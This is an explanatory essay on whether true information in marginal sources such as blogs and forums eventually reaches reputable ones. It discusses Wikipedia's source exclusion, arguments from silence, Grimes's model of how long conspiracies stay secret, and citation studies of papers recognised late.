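# Does true information reliably migrate from marginal sources to reputable ones?

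## The assumption behind excluding sources, and how it can be tested

Source exclusion means leaving out everything in a source because of its reputation, without judging each claim. Editors of the English Wikipedia do this with a public list of sources they have repeatedly argued over. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) counted 356 web domains on the list as of September 2021, 54 of them in categories that editors should not cite in any context. Users of ChatGPT's deep research tool, which searches the web and writes up the results, can restrict it to sites they list, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. A pretraining filter determines which web documents a language model learns from. When Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran a standard one over a sample of the web in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*,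 only 2.1% of the text remained, though much of what was removed was repetitive or not in English.

A marginal source is one without recognised editorial, scholarly or official checking, such as a blog, a forum, a tabloid, an anonymous report or an unreviewed manuscript. A reputable source is one that a given rule or study admits because of its checking procedures or standing, whether or not a particular claim in it is true. Which sources count as marginal or reputable therefore depends on who is classifying them. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, asks for sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy and rules out most self-published material, but makes an exception for established experts writing in their own field. Baigutanova and colleagues note that Wikipedia lists the preprint server arXiv as "generally unreliable", although many researchers in physics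 and mathematics look there first. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, separate outlets by purpose, distinguishing edited journalism, which is bound by editorial standards, from blogs, opinion columns and advocacy sites that mainly express a position. A finding about how often true information moves from marginal to reputable sources under one of these classifications may not hold under another.

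### The redundancy assumption

Most people who exclude sources accept that those sources contain some truth, but expect it to turn up elsewhere. Wikipedia's verifiability policy comes close to saying this when it warns about self-published experts. If the information is suitable for the encyclopedia, it says, "someone else will probably have published it in independent, reliable sources". Wikipedia's essay on tendentious editing, which is advice from contributors and not a rule, is blunter. It says that an editor who wants to vindicate a convicted murderer, or to publicise a theory that scholars have neglected, must "wait until it's been picked up in mainstream journals" or get that to happen. It adds that if a fact is plainly valid and important, finding several reliable citations for it should be trivial.

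This belief is the redundancy assumption. It bundles together three claims:

1. Most true content in marginal sources already has a copy in a reputable source.
2. Most of the remainder crosses over eventually.
3. It crosses soon enough.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A restaurant's phone number is on dozens of sites from the day the restaurant opens, so it doesn't have to move from marginal sources to reputable ones. An employee's anonymous account of fraud has no other copies at first, and it reaches reputable sources only if a reporter or a regulator takes it up. How quickly a fact must get there depends on the reader. A patient choosing a drug needs it much sooner than a historian, who can usually wait ten years.

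In *An Analysis of Structured Data on the Web* (2012), the Yahoo researchers Dalvi, Machanavajjhala and Pang made an early attempt to measure duplication. They took a large database of American businesses, searched Yahoo's stored copy of the web for every page that mentioned one of them, and ranked websites by how many businesses each contained. The ten largest sites together had about 93% of the restaurant phone numbers, but it took at least 10,000 sites to reach 95% of restaurants' own homepage addresses. The top 1,000 sites had at least one review for around 95% of restaurants, but only 80% of all the pages with reviews. A subject can therefore look well covered while a good deal of what people have written about it is on other sites.

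Requiring corroboration changed the result even for phone numbers. Dalvi and colleagues had to go through the top 5,000 sites to find 90% of them on at least five sites each. Content that is redundant when one copy is enough can therefore be scarce under a rule like Wikipedia's, which demands multiple high-quality sources for exceptional claims. The study is old, and it ranked sites by size, not reputation (Yelp is large, but users write its reviews). Still, it shows that the amount of duplication depends heavily on the kind of fact, so no single figure for "the web" can support the first claim.

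Some defenders of exclusion don't rely on this assumption. *Wikipedia Pain* (2024), a post on the software developer Tim Bray's blog, describes a convincing story about the origin of a graphic, told by a former student of the high school where it was first dreamed up. No reliable source had the story, and the writer doubts that it will ever be in Wikipedia, but he thinks the trade-off is "pretty well OK". Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, took a harder line in a 2006 message that the verifiability policy quotes in a footnote: "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". Someone who holds that view can accept that exclusion loses a lot of true information and still support it. Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, a programme for reforming Wikipedia, argues by contrast that banned sources "can contain valid and important information" and proposes that editors cite them with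 a note on how different groups rate them. Neither side can say how much is at stake without an estimate of what true information exclusion leaves out.

### How much goes missing

A claim has migrated when it first appeared in a marginal source and later appears in a reputable one. The capture rate is the share of true claims first made in marginal sources that reach a reputable source within a stated time. The lag is the time between a claim's first appearance in a marginal source and its first appearance in a reputable one. A capture rate means very little without a stated time, since 50% within a week is very different from 50% within thirty years.

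People who build databases of facts consider a similar pair when they choose which websites to draw on. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of that field, lists trustworthiness, coverage and freshness as the marks of a good source, where coverage is how many of the relevant things and properties a site includes. (The philosopher Sanford Goldberg uses "coverage" differently, for how reliably a set of sources would report a fact of a given kind if it were true.) The survey calls estimating a site's coverage an open challenge. Source exclusion selects for trustworthiness, and the redundancy assumption is in effect that the remaining sources will have adequate coverage and freshness without being selected for them.

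The number of true claims missing at time *t* is then

missing(*t*) = *N* × *p* × *u* × (1 − *F*(*t*))

where *N* is the number of claims in the excluded sources, *p* is the share of them that are true, *u* is the share of those true claims with no copy in a reputable source at the start, and *F*(*t*) is the capture rate by time *t* among the claims without a copy.

Some invented numbers show how the parts combine. Suppose the excluded sources hold 10,000 claims, of which 30% are true, and 10% of the true ones have no reputable copy. Exclusion then initially misses 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 300 true claims. If half of these reach a reputable source within a year, 150 are still missing at that point. If 70% eventually do, 90 are missing for good. Exclusion also keeps out the 7,000 false claims, except for those that get into a reputable source by another route, as some will in practice.

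The same invented figures can support either side. The 90 lost claims are 30% of those that needed to cross, which sounds like a serious failure, but 3% of all the true claims in the excluded sources, which sounds like very little. The loss also depends as much on duplication as on migration. If the share of claims without a copy rises from 10% to 40%, the permanent loss rises from 90 claims to 360, even if claims cross at the same rate.

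A decision to exclude sources has to weigh the truths lost against the falsehoods kept out. Somebody who counted only the 90 lost truths would admit every source and take in 7,000 falsehoods, while somebody who counted only the falsehoods would keep excluding sources, since each exclusion can only improve that number. Encyclopedia editors have long argued over this. According to Wikipedia's article on criticism of Wikipedia, a comparison in the journal *Nature* found similar error rates in Wikipedia and *Britannica*. *Britannica*'s editors responded that Wikipedia's errors were usually errors of fact and *Britannica*'s were errors of omission, which they counted in *Britannica*'s favour. *Nature* rejected their response, but the distinction is real, and a reader who needed the omitted fact might have favoured Wikipedia.

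The obvious alternative to excluding whole sources is to check claims one at a time, but even a good check can let in more new false claims than new true ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checkers pass 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. They would immediately recover 270 of the 300 claims at risk, but they would also let in 350 false ones, because false claims far outnumber the true claims that are new. This risk is the best argument for excluding whole sources, though the argument weakens quickly as the share of true claims rises.

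A plain count also treats every claim as equally valuable. Dalvi and colleagues tried to estimate the value of an additional review by comparing how many people looked at an item with how many reviews it already had. On Yelp and Amazon, the number of reviews fell faster than interest did as items became more obscure, so one more review was worth more for an obscure restaurant or product than for a famous one. For films on IMDb, however, an additional review was worth most at middling popularity. If people write about obscure things mainly in excluded sources, losing 3% of claims could mean losing more than 3% of the value. False claims also vary in how much harm they do, from a wrong opening hour to an accusation that ruins somebody.

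Delay is also useful because reputable sources spend some of that time finding out which claims are wrong. Wikipedia's "Let the dust settle" page recommends waiting because first reports of breaking news often include speculation that proves unfounded, and an editor who copies it into an article may have lost interest by the time the newspaper prints its correction. A capture rate of 100% within an hour would suggest that reputable sources were not checking claims before publishing them.

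### Obstacles to measurement

None of the terms in the formula is easy to observe, and the capture rate is the hardest. People remember a blog post that turned out to be right because a newspaper or a court eventually took it up, and they don't remember the equally correct posts that nobody took up. Judging the capture rate from the claims that reached reputable sources is therefore survivorship bias. In the invented example, someone collecting vindicated claims would find 150 successes after a year and no failures.

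The trouble is that the denominator, the total number of true claims, is usually unknown. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015), a paper on combining information from many sources, measures recall, the share of all true statements that a given source supplies. In place of all true statements, it counts only those that at least one source in its training data supplied. In its worked example there are six of these, and one source has four of them, so that source's recall is 0.67. If there were four more true statements that no source contained, the real figure would be 0.4, and no one could tell from the data.

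Time causes a separate distortion, which epidemiologists have studied closely because they face it in every outbreak. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* gives the example of people who developed COVID-19 symptoms and died by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March is in that sample only if they died in under 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died in under five. The average time to death in the sample is therefore too short, and it seems to shrink for people who fell ill later even if the disease has not changed. This distortion, called right truncation, also affects a collection of blog stories that the established press later confirmed. A story from last month can be in the collection only if confirmation took less than a month, so the press will seem to have become quicker recently even if it has not.

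Following every claim, instead of only those that crossed, removes the truncation, but some claims will not have crossed by the time the study ends. Statisticians call these right-censored. After a year in the invented example, 150 claims are outstanding; 60 will cross later and 90 never will, but nobody can yet tell which are which. Any estimate of how much truth is permanently lost is therefore partly a forecast. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* identifies dynamical bias as another hazard, besides censoring and truncation. In a growing epidemic, most cases are recent, and the recent cases that already have an outcome are the ones that reached it quickly. The number of marginal claims also grows, especially online, so a sample of confirmed ones will likewise lean towards short lags.

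Circularity is a worse problem, because waiting longer doesn't fix it. We usually learn that a marginal claim was true when a reputable source confirms it. If that confirmation is the test of truth, every claim that passes has already migrated, and the capture rate is 100% by definition. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), which describes a method for scoring websites by the accuracy of their facts, shows how hard it is to avoid this problem. The method estimates which facts are correct and which sites are accurate at the same time, using each estimate to revise the other, and it takes its starting values from authoritative information. It can give a little-known site a high score, and the paper notes that some less popular sites are very accurate. But the score depends on facts that can be compared with facts elsewhere. Applying it to a claim that only this site makes means assuming that the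 site's unique claims are as accurate as its shared ones, which is a poor assumption for a site that publishes both timetables and rumours.

In a sound test, researchers would list claims from marginal sources before anyone knew which ones reputable sources would pick up. They would follow every claim for a fixed period and establish which were true without relying on the reputable sources under study, using evidence such as a laboratory result, a court's examination of the documents, an official register, or a confession. The way they compiled the list could also bias the result. Dalvi and colleagues started from businesses that Yahoo already knew about, and they acknowledge that this probably made the large sites' coverage look better, since a business that Yahoo had missed could not count as missing from any other site.

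A claim has migrated once it appears in a reputable source, even if nobody notices or believes it there. In the study by Einarsson and colleagues, an AI system at the University of Iceland answered 287 questions about the European Union from the open web. It was instructed to prefer authoritative sources, but it never cited RUV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. Wikipedia's verifiability policy also lets editors omit a fact that has impeccable sources if they agree that it does not improve the article. A study that counts first appearances in print will therefore find a higher capture rate and a shorter lag than one that counts a claim only once other people cite it or act on it.

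## Arguments about whether silence in reputable sources is evidence

Readers rely on the redundancy assumption too. Someone who sees a startling claim on a blog, searches the newspapers and finds nothing will often conclude that the claim is false. Treating a claim's failure to migrate as evidence against it goes further than source exclusion, since an editor can leave a claim out of an encyclopedia without judging whether it is true.

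The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011), in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, defended this kind of reasoning under certain conditions. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, lists five:

1. Source existence: some person or organisation is disposed to report on matters of this kind.
2. Reliable coverage: that source reliably uncovers and publicises such facts.
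3. Sufficient interval: the source has had enough time to find out and report.
4. Silence: the reader has come across no such report.
5. Receptivity: the reader would have come across a report if there had been one.

In Bayruns García's example, an office worker in Manhattan overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses the claim because the *New York Times* would have reported the news on its website within the hour and she would have seen it. All five conditions hold, and she knows there is no war. If her internet connection had been down all morning, the fifth condition would not have held, and she would not have been justified in being so sure.

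Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, combine the first three conditions into one and draw a stronger conclusion. Suppose that, for most claims of some kind, a person who relies on a source has evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. Then lacking enough evidence to justify believing such a claim is enough evidence to justify disbelieving it. They accept that this condition may never hold for some subjects, such as arithmetic. But where it does hold, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong, and they are inclined to think that Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, was not entitled to use it in answer to critics who pointed to the lack of evidence of Iraqi weapons.

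### How much silence should lower belief

These conditions either hold or fail, but coverage comes in degrees, and probability theory can handle that. Let *b* be the reader's initial belief that a claim is true, *c* the probability that reputable sources would have reported it by now if it were true, and *f* the probability that they would have reported it if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the reader's belief after finding only silence should be

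*b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose that 10% of 1,000 claims are true and that reputable sources report 1% of the false ones. (*Der Spiegel*, for example, once put an obituary of the elder George Bush online while he was still alive.) If they report 90% of the true claims, they are silent on 10 truths and 891 falsehoods, so a claim they don't report has a 1.1% chance of being true. If they report only 30% of the true claims, they are silent on 70 truths and the same 891 falsehoods. The chance is then 7.3%, so the reader, who started at 10%, has learned very little from their silence. If sources reported true and false claims equally often, the chance would stay at 10%.

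Sources earn a reputation for accuracy mainly by reporting few false claims (a low *f*), which has almost no effect on how strong their silence is as evidence. With 30% coverage, a claim that reputable sources report has a 77% chance of being true. If they tighten their checks until they report only 0.1% of false claims, that chance rises to 97%, but the chance that an unreported claim is true only falls from 7.3% to 7.2%. If the tighter checks also stop some true stories, silence becomes weaker evidence than it was before. Readers can therefore be wrong to conclude anything from a newspaper's silence, even if they are right to trust everything it prints.

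Silence in reputable sources can be strong evidence that a claim is false even when those sources miss many true claims. In the invented example of 10,000 excluded claims, 150 true ones had still not appeared in a reputable source after a year. If reputable sources had picked up 1% of the 7,000 false claims, the other 6,930 would also be unreported. An unreported claim would then have about a 2% chance of being true, so a reader would be right to doubt it.

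### Coverage depends on the kind of fact

Goldberg himself has warned against using the argument too freely. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), he describes telling a friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend denied it, saying he would have heard. But newspapers had given the fall little attention, because it happened slowly and nobody had to announce it. The friend would, however, have heard if the Eiffel Tower had collapsed. Goldberg says a reader's usual outlets might also never report conditions in the local prison or racist talk inside police departments, and adds that many people still expect the local coverage they had before so many local papers closed.

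Small gaps in coverage also compound. For a fact to reach a reader, some reputable outlet must look into the subject, find the fact and publish it, and the reader must see the result. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, coverage is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Silence then lowers a 10% belief to 3.7%, more than three times the figure for 90% coverage.

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends the argument to science. A layperson who meets an objection to an expert view can reason that if it were any good, experts would have dealt with it, and that if it had changed their minds, the news would have got out. Levy thinks this works for the broad outlines of science that matters to public policy, but fails for details and obscure subjects. A video might claim that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, instead of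 between 2.5 and 4, or give a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. Experts could have accepted either correction years ago without any newspaper mentioning it. Levy says coverage protects people "when and where it really matters". That may be enough for a voter, but an encyclopedia consists largely of details and obscure subjects.

Readers usually can't tell whether reputable sources would have reported a claim if it were true. Bayruns García imagines a white factory worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers in a colleague's neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. He rejects the claim because the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. The claim is true in the example, though he reasons in the same way as the woman in Manhattan. Bayruns García argues that racial injustice keeps such information from spreading in two ways. Prejudice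 makes reporters less likely to believe the witnesses and run the story, and the way an unjust society is organised makes any report less likely to reach people who don't already know. Levy concedes that someone who uses the argument to dismiss bad objections to good science may feel no different from someone who uses it to dismiss good objections to bad science.

The danger grows when a person's sources all leave out the same things, which philosophers call an epistemic bubble. Goldberg gives the example of a devoted Fox News viewer who dismisses sound reports about climate change because Fox hasn't carried them. Each dismissal makes the viewer's sources look more complete, because the viewer assumes the missing report was false. The only way to find out how much the sources miss is to check some of the claims they left out, but a viewer who treats silence as evidence sees no reason to check.

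The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton studied the rules for properly ending an argument. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, classes Goldberg's argument as an extreme case of ending one, because "I would have heard" closes the discussion with hardly any exchange of reasons. For Walton, an argument from ignorance creates only a presumption, and treating that presumption as proof is a fallacy. This reclassifies Goldberg's argument more than it refutes it, but the difference between presumption and proof matters for source exclusion. A presumption against a claim should give way when someone produces documents, but editors who follow the exclusion rule will never weigh documents that are on an excluded site.

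### Whether secrets come out

Many claims in marginal sources concern things that somebody is hiding, and a common answer is that too many people would have known for the secret to last. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long it could. His model in Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives the probability of exposure within *t* years as

*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

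Here *N* is the number of people who know and *p* is each person's chance of leaking in a year. The probability that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the expression in square brackets is the probability that somebody does. Grimes uses it as the yearly rate of exposure and assumes that one leak is enough to expose the secret.

To estimate *p*, he took three schemes that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it came out.

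| Scheme | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, because it was the most favourable to the conspirators. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known that the moon landings were fake, the model gives a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

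The paper soon needed a correction. Grimes had also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die, and his curves for the chance that these had been exposed rose and then fell. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that an exposed secret can't become secret again. The original formula is valid only when the number of people stays constant. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced it for the other cases with one that adds up the risk over time. For a single event whose keepers die off, this raised the number of people at which the chance of exposure within ten years passes 5% from around 650 to around 1,328. The error hardly affected the moon-landing figure, because so few people would have died in under four years.

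Another problem is that the formula's results depend on the unit of time, because the expression in brackets can't exceed one, which limits the rate to one exposure per unit. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used essentially the same leak rate but counted in weeks, and found that a plot among 886,640 drug-company employees had a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. If he had counted in years, the formula would have given about three years for the same people and the same rate.

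The headcounts matter far more. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes counts whole institutions, although most of NASA's staff would not have needed to know about a hoax. Hagen suggests a few hundred people might have been enough. Changing only NASA's headcount to 300 raises the time to a 95% chance of exposure from 3.7 years to about 2,400. But the same mistake affects Grimes's leak rate. If only 300 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, the rate would be a hundred times higher and the time about 26 years. The model's estimate can range from about 4 to 2,400 years depending on guesses about who knew, so it can't show that a particular secret would have come out by now.

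At Grimes's preferred leak rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 people has a 4% chance of exposure within ten years and an 18% chance within fifty. These figures give limited support to his summary, which says that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable".

Survivorship bias is a deeper problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all secrets have a 10% yearly rate of exposure and the other half have a rate of 0.1%. After twenty years, 86% of the first group and 2% of the second would have come out. Nearly 98% of the exposed secrets would belong to the first group, and someone who studied only exposed secrets would conclude that secrets rarely last, even though 56% of all the secrets would still be hidden. Grimes acknowledges that his choice of cases may have inflated his estimate of the leak rate, but expects his cautious assumptions elsewhere to more than make up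 for it. Neither he nor anyone else has unexposed secrets to check this against, although researchers have found indirect ways to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden.

Grimes also assumes that a leak exposes the secret, but Hagen shows that this was not so even in Grimes's own three cases. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little came of it. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and William Binney, also spoke out before Edward Snowden provided documents in 2013. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst had written hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public. Doctors had published findings from the Tuskegee study in medical journals while it was still running. Grimes therefore measured something closer to the time until someone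 produced proof that officials could not dismiss. Klein's allegation had reached reputable newspapers by 2006, but the surveillance did not become an acknowledged fact until seven years later.

### What gatekeepers gain and lose

Coverage depends on editors, reporters and officials, who have reasons both to take up a marginal claim and to leave it alone. The main reason to take it up is competition. A newspaper that breaks a true story gains readers and prestige, and one that holds it back may see a rival print it first. Scientists similarly compete for priority. Competition also means that a claim needs only one willing outlet. If five newspapers would each report a given truth with probability 0.3, and they decide independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one reports it. If each also prints 1% of false claims, silence from all five should lower a reader's probability that a claim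 is true from 10% to 1.9%.

Newspapers don't decide independently, though. They take stories from the same news agencies, consult the same experts and worry about the same legal threats. If one obstacle stops all five, the chance that any of them reports the story is still 30%, and silence from all five is no stronger evidence than silence from one.

Checking a tip costs money, and most tips lead nowhere. Suppose an editor receives 100 tips, of which 5 are true, and checking each one costs £2,000. If the checks confirm 3 of the 5, each confirmed story costs about £67,000. If instead 20 of the tips are true and the checks confirm 12, each costs about £17,000. An editor who values an exclusive at £50,000 will investigate the second batch and discard the first, including its five true tips. The risk of a libel action strengthens this preference, because the first batch contains more false accusations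 for every true one. In England, a newspaper that relies on truth as its defence must prove that the story is true, so an editor may believe a story and still not dare to print it.

Encyclopedias and search tools exclude sources in which few claims are true. Reporters also have the least reason to check claims from those sources, so when the press is silent about one, the most likely explanation is that no reporter looked into it. This weakens the argument from silence where people most want to use it. Silence after an investigation is much better evidence that a claim is false, but readers seldom know whether anyone investigated.

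Official sources are easier to use. A reporter can quote a police statement in minutes, and the law gives some protection to fair reports of official proceedings. Crime reporters also depend on the police for information, which they risk losing if they accuse the police of wrongdoing. Hagen cites the philosopher Lee Basham, who argues that some stories are so "toxic" that senior editors will block them, and that reporters who expect this stop pursuing them. Hagen admits that Basham's case is far from decisive. Partisan outlets readily publish stories that damage the other side, so the effect should be strongest where all the main parties want to avoid the subject.

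Someone who rejects a true report often faces no consequences. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a mathematical model of how groups within Britain's health service come to reject reports from staff, argues that until somebody investigates the first rejection, the people responsible have the same incentives as before and no reason to treat the next report differently. Unlike a newspaper editor, whose rivals might print a story the editor turns down, a hospital manager who receives a complaint about a colleague usually has no rivals, and the complaint may never reach anyone who competes to publish it.

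## Citation studies of papers recognised late

Scientists list the earlier papers they draw on, so it is easier to find out when people took up a claim in science than in a newsroom or a hospital. Some papers collect hardly any citations for years and then a great many, which information scientists call delayed recognition. Most of these papers were in reputable journals from the start, so their citation histories can show only how long a claim may go unused in a reputable source, not whether it migrated there from a marginal one.

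The standard example is Gregor Mendel, who presented his experiments on pea plants in Brünn (now Brno) in 1865 and published them the next year. Botanists with similar results drew attention to the paper in 1900, sixteen years after his death. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) reports that Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, challenged the story of the paper's neglect in a two-page note in 1970. Other authors had cited the paper about a dozen times before 1900, and some historians argue that they understood it well enough. These historians think Mendel was studying how hybrids behave, and that biologists read a general theory of heredity into the paper only in 1900, when they were looking for one.

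In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed that such delays occur when a discovery is premature, meaning that scientists can't connect it logically to what they already accept, as happened with the finding that genes are made of DNA. Garfield introduced the term "delayed recognition" in 1980 and later gave it a numerical test, which requires a paper to have ten citations or fewer after ten years and a tenfold increase by twenty. Mir and Ausloos applied the test to Garfield's own 1980 article. It failed because it had 21 citations by 1990, 16 of them from Garfield. It does qualify under a later definition that ignores self-citations, because other people cited it only 10 times up to 2004 and then 20 times between 2007 and 2010.

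By 2004 Garfield had come to doubt that late recognition mattered much. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, reported that only 60 of 450,000 papers from 1980, or 1.3 in 10,000, had few citations at first and a great many later. That figure comes from *Better late than never?* (Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, 2003), which also found that 25% of all the papers had more than 15 citations by 2000, but only 0.3% of those uncited in their first five years did. Glänzel and Garfield were defending the use of citation counts to evaluate scientists, and 60 exceptions probably matter little for that purpose. But most of the 450,000 papers never became important, so the figure doesn't show what share of the important ones were recognised late.

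### Sleeping beauties

The popular name for these papers comes from van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004), which describes each one by three measures:

- Length of sleep: how many years the paper goes with few citations.
- Depth of sleep: how many citations a year it gets in that time. An average of one or less is a deep sleep.
- Intensity of awakening: how many citations it gets in the four years afterwards.

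Of about a million articles from 1988, 48 slept deeply for ten years and then drew more than 20 citations in the next four. The chance of waking from a deep sleep fell steeply with its length. Across all the years van Raan examined, the number of sleeping beauties was roughly proportional to the length of sleep to the power −2.7, so doubling the length cut the number to about 15%. Doubling the intensity of the awakening cut it to about 1%. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), van Raan and Winnink found that the number fell slightly faster with length among medical papers from around 2000, to about an eighth for each doubling.

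The most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in four. Joseph Polchinski had meanwhile rediscovered the phenomenon it described, and a colleague at the Santa Barbara institute where Romans wrote the paper remembered Romans's work. If the colleague had forgotten, physicists would still have had the result, but the paper would have remained uncited. Citation histories therefore miss neglected findings that return only through rediscovery, which may be common.

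### The beauty coefficient

Van Raan had to decide how long a sleep must last and how sharp an awakening must be. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a score without such cut-offs, the beauty coefficient. Let *c*(*t*) be a paper's citations in year *t* after publication, and let *m* be the year in which it gets the most. Draw a straight line from its citations in year 0 to its citations in year *m*:

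*r*(*t*) = *c*(0) + *t* × [*c*(*m*) − *c*(0)] / *m*

The coefficient *B* adds up how far the paper falls short of that line each year, divided by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none):

*B* = the sum, from *t* = 0 to *m*, of [*r*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)] / max(1, *c*(*t*))

Here is an invented paper whose citations peak in year 5:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
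| Citations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Straight line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortfall after division | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 10, which is the paper's coefficient. The coefficient would have been 20 if the paper had received no citations before year 5, and 0 if its citations had risen steadily along the line.

Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 22.4 million papers in the sciences and social sciences, published from 1900 onwards. Most scores were low, but they ranged up to 11,600, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption scored highest, and its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. A 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide came second. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2007, when researchers wanted the method for work on graphene.

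Earlier researchers had considered late recognition rare, partly because they had less data. Glänzel and colleagues followed papers for 21 years and van Raan's records began in 1980, so neither could have found a paper that went largely uncited for fifty years. Ke and colleagues also had citations from every discipline. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field, so a search of physics journals alone would miss many cases of late recognition.

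The rest of the disagreement is about which papers to count as sleeping beauties. Van Raan had already described the distribution as continuous and estimated that looser criteria would give 100 to 1,000 sleeping beauties a year. Aghayeva, in *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, writes that the 2015 study by Ke and colleagues raised the estimated share at least 100-fold from van Raan's 0.01%, which would make it 1% or more. But Ke and colleagues give no such share, because they don't separate sleeping beauties from other papers.

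Taking the top 1% of scores would be a poor way to identify sleeping beauties. The cutoff would be a coefficient of about 33. A paper with no citations until year 10 scores 36 if it gets eight that year, and one with none until year 50 scores 49 if it gets just two. Few people would call either a great rediscovery. But a citation history that van Raan and Winnink use to illustrate a sleeping beauty, with 15 citations in its best year, scores only about 25 and would miss the cutoff.

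### How common late recognition is

Newer studies have not settled how often papers are recognised late, because each still chooses its own criteria. *Sleeping Beauties in Anatomy Literature* (Malgard, Fazeli-Varzaneh and colleagues, 2025) found 927 sleeping beauties among 150,726 papers, but its criteria were loose enough that the paper with the highest coefficient had only 31 citations in total. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) used much stricter criteria, counting only papers that averaged at least five citations a year for ten years after waking.

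| Study | Papers counted | Test of late recognition | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Raan (2004) | About 1,000,000 from 1988, all fields | At most 10 citations in ten years, then more than 20 in four | 0.005% |
| Glänzel and Garfield | 450,000 from 1980, all sciences | Few citations in the first years, then at least 50 by 2000 and far more than is usual for the journal | 0.013% |
| Van Raan (2015) | 1,035,533 in physics that had at most 10 citations in ten years | At least 50 citations in the next ten years | 0.04% |
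| Van Raan and Winnink | About 4.3 million in medicine that had at most 5 citations in five years | At least 25 citations in the next five years | 0.12% |
| Malgard and colleagues | 150,726 in anatomy, 1970–2010 | Under one citation a year for ten years, then a peak of at least five | 0.6% |

The shares differ by a factor of more than 100, but differences in the tests and the choice of papers could account for most of that. Van Raan and Winnink applied one test throughout, so their study is better evidence of a trend. Relative to the number of medical papers, five-year sleepers roughly doubled between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, but by 2007 they had fallen to about the same level as twenty years earlier.

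Late recognition can be rare among all papers and still fairly common among those that turn out to be important. In *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas* (2025), Tao, Liu and colleagues calculated the beauty coefficient for physics papers published between 1892 and 2011, and reported significant delays for 33% of the highly cited ones. Their conclusion refers to "most" high-impact research, which a third doesn't support. They also don't state how high a coefficient counts as a significant delay, so the exact figure means little.

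### Chance awakenings and patents

Some papers may be recognised late by chance. If each paper collects citations at random, then among a million papers a few will have few citations for a decade and then many within a few years. In *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, Burrell (2005) used a standard statistical model and concluded that moderate cases of late recognition might well be expected by chance. The model did not account for the extreme cases, which Burrell thought might have been ahead of their time.

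Copying references can also make a paper take off late. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury simulated scientists who cite a few random recent papers and copy other references from those papers' lists. One simulated paper languished for ten years and then took off, although nobody had discovered anything new about it. Ke and colleagues tested the role of chance by shuffling the citations among real physics papers while keeping each paper's total the same. The highest coefficient after shuffling was 30, while a real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. So luck is a poor explanation for the most dramatic cases, but a mild awakening is weak evidence that anyone had overlooked something valuable.

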